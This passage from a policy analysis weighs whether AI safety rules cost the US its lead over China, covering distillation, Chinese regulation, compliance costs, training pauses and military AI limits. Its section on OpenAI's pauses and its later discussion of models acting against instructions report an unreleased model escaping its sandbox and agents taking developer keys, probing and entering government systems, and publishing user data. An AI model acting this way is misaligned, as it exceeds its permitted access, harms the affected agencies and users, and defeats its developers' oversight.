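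Forecasts of how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current position are less certain. Based on the trend as of July, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview's overall score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of about nine to 14 months. That forecast was probably too slow, at least for hacking, given the September report that Zhipu's newest open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview.

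### How leads erode

Catching up is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which methods work, so a follower can skip many of the failed experiments. Lambert attributes Kimi K3 to good work on familiar parts of the problem, such as data, algorithms and model design, much of which researchers in both countries discuss in public.

Researchers also carry knowledge between countries when they move, although Wang thinks this mostly helps the United States. Many Chinese researchers move there for higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. Some knowledge is stolen. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets about chips and data centers while he was working with Chinese companies. Stolen model weights would matter more because a thief could use them immediately, but a competent government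 that stole them would probably keep the theft secret.

There is more evidence of distillation, which a rival can do through an ordinary customer account. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents on the subject. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used 10,750 training examples made from these answers to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation suits a company short of chips, because it can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times. But the Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

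People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the developers' work replied that it was one of several factors, including engineering and data.

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively. According to Parekh, who summarizes reporting by The Information, Chinese researchers say that the companies now put a statistical fingerprint in their models' text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap, which they put at three to six months, would grow to nine months if they completely lost access to American outputs. Their estimate implies that distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, or between a third and two-thirds of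 what it would otherwise be. The researchers were talking among themselves and had little reason to exaggerate, but this was still a forecast.

There is some early evidence that they were right to worry. One person told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Zhipu had delayed its three-trillion-parameter model, GLM-5.5. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The November chip rule hit Chinese developers at almost the same time, so nobody will be able to say exactly how much of any later slowdown came from the rule and how much from the safeguards.

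### What could make the lead last

Wang used to expect China to win in the long run. It has more researchers and has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. He changed his mind over the past year, mainly because America's lead in compute keeps growing. He thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

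Revenue helps pay for that compute. Zhipu took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while the largest American laboratories sell billions of dollars of AI a year. Investors can make up part of the difference, and Zhipu's market value rose about tenfold, to $65 billion, in the months after it went public in January. But the chip rule makes it harder for a company that relies on investors to keep persuading them.

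At a conference in Beijing, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several startups put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. One speaker thought even that might be "highly optimistic". But they spoke before Kimi K3 came out, and companies that want government support may prefer to sound worried.

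Abiri is right that any particular advantage disappears within months. But American companies have kept finding new ones, and no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Whether the American lead is worth protecting therefore depends on what a country can do with a lead of a few months.

### Could a few months be decisive?

The best argument that a short lead matters starts with the speed of progress. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the longest tasks, measured in hours of human work, that it can complete half the time. According to scaling01, time horizons in software engineering have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a rival six months behind can do tasks only about a third as long, and one eight months behind can do tasks a quarter as long. If this continues for two or three more years, AI would be able to do projects that take people months or years.

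AI that does AI research could turn this into a much larger advantage. Suppose the leader's AI triples the speed of its research and the rival gets equally good AI six months later. During those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 18. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap between their systems has tripled. Aschenbrenner makes a more extreme version of this argument, that a one-year lead could grow into decades.

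A temporary lead would be enough if the leader used it to do something its rival couldn't undo. Hacking is the most plausible example. For some months in 2026, American laboratories had models that could take full control of a program in about half the cases where the best Chinese model always failed. A government with exclusive use of such a tool could break into a rival's networks and leave ways to return, or repair its own software before the rival caught up. This advantage seems to have lasted about five months, long enough for a well-prepared agency to do a good deal.

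The argument has several weak points. It depends on a government being able to use new models as soon as they appear. That may be true of an intelligence agency, but armies buy new weapons so slowly that a six-month lead in AI is worth much less to them. The argument also depends on the leader keeping the tools that speed up research to itself, but Kimi K3 was already level with Anthropic's best public model at writing the fast, specialized chip code that makes experiments cheaper to run. The biggest weakness is that the threefold speedup in the example is invented, and there is no reliable public measurement yet of how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory.

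Anyone convinced by the case should also care more about secrecy than release dates. A lab's researchers can use a model before its release, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and a quick release lets rivals begin distilling it.

### What a Chinese developer must do

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China, but not to research or to models that a company uses only internally.

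A company whose service could influence public opinion, which includes any popular chatbot, must file a description of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. Its training data must come from lawful sources, and its model's answers must respect "core socialist values". As Abiri notes, the regulator dropped its proposals to license every provider and to require providers to ensure that generated content was true, but kept the rest. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services.

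In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that explains what companies have to test. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The committee turned this document into a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

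The government has added other duties since then. From September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden markers in the files. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, though in it the government mostly promises to support research and monitor risks more closely. In December 2025 the regulator also proposed rules for companion chatbots, including a duty to step in when a user seems suicidal.

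### Political control and safety testing

Most of these duties concern what a model tells the public. The first group of the 31 risks covers content that violates core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the government. Other groups cover discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and reputation. None directly covers a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, two of the dangers that American frontier safety bills address. A 2025 government framework discusses such risks, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but both are voluntary.

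In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so Zhipu's service might block more requests. But GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it the same way.

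Chinese developers who can teach a model what to avoid about Tiananmen Square could presumably teach it to refuse help with a virus, but they have less legal reason to do so. American developers also have few legal duties to block biological questions, and much of the blocking they do is voluntary.

### Is enforcement lenient on purpose?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that outsiders misread China's AI rules when they focus on the restrictions. In her 2025 article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that the laws give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to industry that the state supports growth. Abiri quotes her conclusion that this strategy may give Chinese firms a "short-term competitive advantage" over European and American ones. Zhang doesn't recommend copying the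 strategy. She thinks lenient rules could lag behind the technology until a serious accident happens.

The change from the 2023 draft to the final measures supports her view, since the regulator removed the two duties that would have burdened companies most. Chinese leaders also talk about AI much as American ones do. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he told them to master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri sees a version of the American argument here, in which Beijing gives up restraint to win. He admits the evidence is circumstantial, because the Chinese government doesn't hold open hearings on its rules.

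There is also evidence against her view. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model failed its first government review for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. American investors describe similar delays as fatal. The regulator also said that in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including some that hadn't registered.

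Officials could be strict about political speech and unregistered apps while doing little about copyright, privacy or dangerous abilities. Most of the evidence fits that description, so Zhang is probably right about the areas that matter for AI safety but less right about the overall burden on companies.

Leniency can also end suddenly. In 2020 the government cracked down on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and on other technology companies it had allowed to grow for years. Wang writes that the leaders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team can't forget it. The risk of a crackdown isn't a legal duty, but it may well discourage investors and founders more than a filing requirement does.

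### What the comparison supports

Chinese developers closed most of the gap in user votes between January 2024 and February 2025, while the 2023 measures were in force. So a country can require companies to register and test a chatbot before launch and still make rapid progress. This is evidence against the claim that any regulation before release makes a country lose the race.

Chinese developers might have moved even faster without the rules, and they had help from distillation, rented American chips and published research. They were also behind, and a two-month wait for approval may hurt a follower less than a leader. The measures don't restrict training, so a Chinese laboratory can build the largest model it can afford and use it for research while it waits for permission to offer it to the public.

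The comparison is more useful for individual rules. California's SB 53 doesn't require approval before launch, so the Chinese process is probably a heavier burden for a company with a popular chatbot. China has no close equivalent to the ban on risky releases in New York's original RAISE bill or to the compute cap in Josh Becker's California bill. Supporters of the race argument can fairly say that Beijing doesn't cap its own developers' compute, although U.S. export controls limit how much they can get.

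## How much do safety rules slow developers, and what do they buy?

Chinese developers trail American ones by months, so it makes sense to measure the delay from an American safety rule in days. The laws that California and New York have passed seem to cause almost no delay. Some newer proposals would deliberately hold models back and could use up a good part of the lead. Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026 after its own systems misbehaved, though no law required it to.

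### Staff, money and days before release

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that employs him, opposed New York's RAISE Act and made one of the few estimates of the work needed to comply with such a law. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), he asked leading chatbots to read the June 2025 version of the bill and guess how many hours a frontier developer would need. They answered 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. The highest first-year figure is about one and a half people's work. At $395 an hour, a contract rate for software engineers that Rinehart quotes elsewhere, it would cost $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold for a large developer. The version the chatbots read was also stricter than the law New York eventually adopted.

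Chatbots' guesses about compliance costs are poor evidence, and official estimates aren't much better. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden for developers of advanced models. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. Chatbots' estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Three trade associations called the official figure far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at up to $815,500 a year. Congress's auditors once found one federal paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But even if the highest guess for the RAISE Act is too low by a factor of ten, the cost would be $11 million, which is very little for a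 company with billions of dollars in sales.

These estimates cover office work and leave out most of the testing. That omission matters less if companies already run the tests, as the large laboratories said they did.

SB 53 requires similar administrative work. A large developer has to review its safety plan every year, update it within 30 days of a material change and run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, according to the National Law Review. Neither state makes a company wait before releasing a model. New York, for example, lets developers publish the required report on the day the model comes out, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

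California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, kept releasing frontier models all year. The delays they announced came from their own safety concerns. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York won't enforce its law until January 2027, so there is no evidence from New York yet.

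The European Union asks more of developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company that signs it can more easily show that it obeys the EU's AI Act. Makers of the most advanced models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. CSET judges that the code's safety chapter goes well beyond what the industry was doing, so complying probably takes more work than in California.

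The best-known European cost figures don't apply well to these companies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. €400,000 is about 17 percent of the cost of a €2.4 million project, but 0.4 percent of the cost of a €100 million training run. Economists also disagreed about which costs to count. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a study that included the cost of a quality-management system, which was hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff called including it misleading because most AI companies already had such a system.

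Some European customers have waited longer for products. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Companies have mostly not carried out threats to leave. Sam Altman suggested in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, as Abiri notes, but the company stayed and later signed the code. Withholding the model lost Meta some business and left Europeans without a product, but Meta's American researchers could keep working with it.

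### What economists know about rules and innovation

The strongest evidence that regulation holds back invention comes from France. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied firms near 50 employees, the size at which French labor law adds many obligations. They found a dip in patenting among firms just below the threshold. Rising export demand normally encourages firms to innovate, but firms about to cross the threshold responded less. The economists estimated that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by roughly 5 percent. Most of the loss was in small improvements, and radical inventions suffered much less.

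This is careful work, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI. A firm with 49 employees can avoid the French rules by not hiring anyone else, but a laboratory with $450 million in revenue won't turn away customers to avoid a million dollars of compliance work. The mechanism does carry over, since any law that exempts small companies gives some of them a reason to stay small.

Rebecca Janßen and her coauthors studied the GDPR, the EU data-protection law that took effect in 2018, by following 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The study compares the store before and after the law, so other changes during those years may explain part of the drop. Most app makers were small, and the GDPR applied to them regardless of size. The findings are therefore a reasonable warning about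 AI rules that apply to everybody, but weak evidence about rules that cover only a few very large companies.

Abiri argues that regulation often speeds up innovation, and he relies on evidence from environmental rules. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued, largely from company cases, that well-designed pollution rules push firms to find savings they had overlooked, and that these savings can sometimes exceed the cost of complying. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the statistical studies in 2017. They found that the rules generally did little harm to competitiveness and did encourage cleaner technology, but that the benefits didn't seem large enough to repay the regulated firms. So the research supports Abiri's claim much less well than it supports the weaker claim that regulation costs less than firms fear.

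This research doesn't transfer neatly to AI either. A steel mill can keep producing while it spends 1 percent more on filters. In AI the worry is lost time. A rule that cost nothing but delayed every model by three months would look like a light burden in these studies, though it would set developers back in a race. None of the studies measures delays to frontier AI models.

### The investors' best case: small firms

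A fixed amount of paperwork is a bigger burden for a small company. At the roughly $100 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, the highest chatbot estimate, 2,810 hours, comes to about $280,000. That would be more than 9 percent of the money a startup with $3 million in the bank has. The founders would also do much of this work themselves, which would leave them less time to build the product.

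How much this matters depends on whether a law applies to startups. In January 2026, the law firm Burgher Gray warned in *New York's RAISE Act* that New York's law would cover them. The version it analyzed treated a model as a frontier model if a company had distilled it from a larger one and spent more than $5 million on compute. Well-funded startups could have met that definition with models far from the frontier.

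Lawmakers then rewrote the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it now covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. At $2 an hour, $5 million would rent 2.5 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Even at its full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, the chip would do about 9 × 10^24 operations in that time, less than a tenth of the threshold. The act also leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, as most AI startups do.

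Burgher Gray also asked whether the law would burden American developers and leave foreign rivals alone. The amended act applies to anyone who offers a covered model in New York, wherever the company is based. But the heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, several times what Zhipu took in during 2025, so a threshold meant to protect American startups can exempt a leading Chinese laboratory. This puts American companies at little disadvantage while the duties are light, but it would be a serious objection to a law that imposed heavy duties at the same threshold.

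Rules unrelated to frontier models are a bigger concern for startups. California has added privacy rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. According to figures Rinehart collects, the state's economists put the first-year cost at about $3.4 billion, and as many as 52,326 businesses could have to comply. The GDPR study is relevant to laws like these. Such laws may well be too expensive, but it is hard to see how requirements such as opt-out notices would affect a military race with China.

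Safety rules can also hurt startups indirectly. If a rule delays the release of a new model, every company that builds on the model gets it late, even if small firms are exempt from the rule.

### How much of the lead a delay uses up

Take a lead of seven and a half months, the middle of the range that David Sacks gave in June, or about 228 days. Call the leader's delay *d* and the lead *L*. Some of the delay may also hold back the rival, because the rival learns from the leader's models. If the rival suffers a share *f* of the delay, the part of the lead that the leader loses is

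*d* × (1 − *f*) / *L*

*f* is 0 if the rival is unaffected and 0.5 if it loses half as much time as the leader. The 0.5 is a defensible guess, because DeepSeek's own researchers expected to fall months further behind without American models' outputs.

| Delay | Rival unaffected | Rival loses half as much |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3% of the lead | 1.5% |
| Six weeks | 18% | 9% |
| 5 percent slower, for one year | 8% | 4% |
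| 5 percent slower, for three years | 24% | 12% |

A lasting slowdown keeps shrinking a developer's lead, while a single delay shrinks it only once. Still, a leader that was 5 percent slower than an unaffected rival would take twelve and a half years to lose its whole lead. A law that required a six-week pause every year would eliminate the lead in a little over five years.

The calculation is crude in at least two ways. It assumes that a week's delay sets progress back by a week, which is true only if everyone stops work. It also assumes steady progress, so it underestimates the setback if the delayed model would have helped to build its successor.

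### Anthropic's six weeks

Both assumptions matter in the case of Anthropic's training delay. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted it and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. He wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

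Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By a simple calculation, a pause of that length uses up 18 percent of a seven-and-a-half-month lead over China. It would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI if that lead were three months.

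The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to slow down far more, came up with a much smaller number. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland reports that in the group's model, the pause delays dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, or about 1 percent of the lead. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, and the training run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn in December.

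Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. This promise looks smaller but may slow the company more. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waits of 14 and 60 days would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table compares their results and Lifland's with the 228-day lead.

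| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining pause | Dangerous abilities | 2 to 3 days | 1% |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | 6% |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 16% |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | 27% |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 55% |

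A wait applies to every new model, so its effects add up, but slowly, because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only a little worse. Lifland's figures depend on a speculative model of how AI would speed up its own development, and he warns that they are very uncertain. His results for the longer wait also assume that it covers every small improvement, starting in January 2027. People on either side of the debate could still use the figures. Lifland thinks most of these delays are too short to make superintelligence safe. A reader who mainly fears China can take some comfort from the results for a 14-day wait, but has reason to worry about a 60-day wait that Chinese laboratories don't observe.

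Some people who want a slowdown think Anthropic has offered next to nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

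If Anthropic pauses for six weeks and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers to OpenAI, but the best American model may arrive no later and the national lead over China hardly changes. Companies therefore have more reason than governments to fear acting alone, and a law that bound all of them would remove much of that reason. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described this pressure on both companies and countries and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

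### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training because of security incidents. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company first paused in July, after the disclosure of an attack on Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had moved resources from frontier training to safety.

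The second pause came on September 25. OpenAI had been reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents, while searching federal websites, did things nobody had asked for. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for accessing government data. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The evaluation group Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's site. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

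OpenAI suspended training of its models and four days later released a new one that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) from Le Recul, a small French site that checks AI companies' promises. So a company can stop training and still compete for customers with models it has already finished.

These pauses suggest that safety work doesn't always slow developers down. A week of extra testing uses up about 3 percent of the lead, but if it prevented an accident that would have stopped training for a month, the company would save time overall. Nobody can show that SB 53 or the EU's code would have prevented the incidents at OpenAI, which happened despite the company's own safety tests. But an estimate of how much rules slow developers should subtract the stoppages they prevent, and the investors'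 arguments leave this out.

### Stolen weights

The concession claim is weakest for security rules. Suppose Chinese intelligence stole the weights of the best unreleased American model and the theft wiped out the whole 228-day lead. A security measure that delayed the leader by a week would then break even, counting only its effect on the race, if it made such a theft about 3 percentage points less likely. Anthropic's pause would have to cut the risk by 18 points if it really delayed progress by six weeks, but by only about 1 point if Lifland's figure is right.

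The example exaggerates the damage from a theft. China would get the model but would have fewer chips to run it on, and it wouldn't get the researchers who could build the next one. If a theft erased only a third of the lead, each of those break-even figures would triple. Even so, 3 points is a modest gain to expect from six weeks of security work, if Lifland is right about how much that work would slow developers.

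American law requires little security for model weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no standard for that protection. The EU's code calls for adequate physical and computer security. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for much stronger security than either does.

### Misuse by foreign governments and criminals

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that people in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere had used its Claude models for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. It described five cases in which Claude's help could have contributed to biological weapons. Google has said that actors linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran tried to use its Gemini models for hacking and espionage. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) includes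 both companies' statements in its account of an analysis published in September 2026.

An American model without safeguards can thus help the rivals the race argument is about. Requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities, and to watch for customers who use them, keeps some of that help from those rivals. The benefit is temporary, because an attacker whom Anthropic turns away can wait for an open-weight model that does the same thing, but the delay gives defenders a few months to repair their software. Anthropic and Google found this misuse without being legally required to look for it, so a law would add the most at companies that look less carefully.

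### Models that act against instructions

OpenAI's incidents were relatively harmless. The agents on federal websites gathered only public information, and both affected agencies said they had found no damage. Le Recul also lists more worrying cases from the weeks between the two pauses, in which OpenAI's models got into four Australian government systems, published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and created nearly a million encoded links.

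Rules that apply when a company releases a model come too late for some of these incidents. OpenAI hadn't released the model that escaped its sandbox. SB 53 requires a developer's plan to cover how it uses models internally, but the detailed report on each model is due only at release. The duty to report critical safety incidents probably doesn't cover an agent that reposts public documents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a way to close that gap. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with roughly the access employees have. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners that bank regulators keep on site. Evaluators can read the same logs as the staff without delaying anything, so the arrangement seems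 to provide a lot of oversight for very little lost time.

His proposal to let a government agency block a training run if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards is much more burdensome. Parekh calls it something close to a license to train. Nobody can say in advance how long the delay would be. It might be zero for a careful company or six months for a careless one, and a slow or badly run agency could impose long delays on everyone. OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They name no regulator or waiting period, according to Parekh, so the companies would choose how much the plan slows them.

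### Would China slow down too?

The analysis that ChinaTechNews summarizes argues that safety rules would impose little burden and would slow China as well. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes China's reliance on distillation to its limited compute, which he puts at about a tenth of America's. The analysis compares America to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who must slow down when the boat does.

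In the calculation above, this means setting *f* at 1, so that no American delay ever shrinks the lead. The evidence supports a lower value, since losing American outputs would slow DeepSeek but come nowhere near stopping it. Chinese laboratories also have their own researchers and data, and American companies have copied several of their ideas.

The comparison to a boat and a skier fits a slowdown that lasts for years better than a short pause, the kind of delay American companies have actually tried. A skier keeps gliding for a while after the boat slows down. Similarly, if American companies released nothing new for six weeks, Chinese developers could spend that time copying models already on sale, and the gap would shrink. They would feel the lack of new models only after learning most of what they could from the existing ones.

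If Chinese progress depends heavily on the outputs of American models, American companies could slow China by guarding those outputs better, without slowing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to do this. The better they succeed, the less Chinese progress will depend on American progress, and the more an American delay would help China catch up.

The analysis is better supported when it points out that Beijing has its own worries about AI. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for strong regulation, and in September China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for a global framework agreed by consensus. Such speeches are easy to make, but they are at least as informative about Chinese intentions as the assumption that China would never slow down.

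China's choices matter more if safety work needs more time. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before the most dangerous abilities arrive. That is one and a half to three times America's lead over China. America couldn't take that much time alone without falling behind, unless chip controls and better protection against distillation held China back for most of it. Amodei wants those measures and talks with Beijing.

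Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he would pause AI research now and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If talks failed, he would want America to resume as slowly as it could without losing. Few people on either side believe a lead of a few months gives enough time for all the caution they would like.

In September Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts, according to Condon. Amodei welcomed the incident-reporting hotline that came out of the visit. Later that week Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

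## Do limits on military use of AI cost the armed forces an advantage?

Unlike a safety law, which slows the companies that develop AI, a limit on military use binds the armed forces themselves, so an enemy that ignores it could gain on the battlefield at once. This is the most direct form of the claim that regulation concedes an advantage to rivals. It should be easier to test than the claim about startups and state laws, but armies keep most of the evidence secret.

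### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which was first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It is an internal order, not a law. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version missed a chance to clarify the term. A commander might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by choosing an area and an hour and letting the weapon select and attack targets within those limits.

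The Pentagon has to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops get it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. So the senior review mostly doesn't apply to missile defense and hacking, where machines most clearly outpace people. It could still delay an attack drone that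 hunts for its own targets, but the length of the delay is unknown because the Pentagon doesn't publish which weapons it has reviewed or how long each review took.

### "Speed wins"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shifted the emphasis to speed on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He refers to an "AI arms race", writes that "speed wins", and tells his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". This instruction assumes the last condition of the concession claim, that extra speed brings more security than danger, but he does not estimate either risk.

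Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement Congress hasn't written into law. Most of Directive 3000.09 isn't written into law, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. In May 2025 he had already cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing from 94 people to 46.

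He also writes that the United States is already ahead, with better models, more computing power and two decades of combat data that "no other military can replicate". If so, the armed forces have some time to test. He might answer that a lead disappears when nobody uses it. That is a fair point about an army that takes 12 years to field a weapon, but a weaker one about a few weeks of testing.

The memorandum also directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over this clause.

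### Google leaves Project Maven

Companies had refused military work before. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software. After its role became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

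In 2019, Palantir cofounder Peter Thiel accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not with the American one. Google denied working with the Chinese military. By that December, according to Business Insider, Palantir had taken on Maven work. Microsoft and Amazon also received contracts. The first report of Palantir's role came about nine months after Google left, but the real gap may have been much shorter, since Google kept working until the contract ended and other contractors were already on the project.

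Nobody has shown publicly that the military lost anything because of such limits. Maven grew into one of the Pentagon's most important AI programs. In February 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Palantir won a $480 million contract for the system that year, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Researchers at CSET reported that an Army unit using Maven in exercises could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of 2,000. Maven can't account for all of that difference, since much else improved in 20 years and an exercise is easier than an invasion.

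Google was among the best in the world at image recognition in 2018, so Project Maven might have improved faster if Google had stayed, but no one can test this. One company's refusal probably does little to weaken the military when others are willing to take its place. Google itself dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

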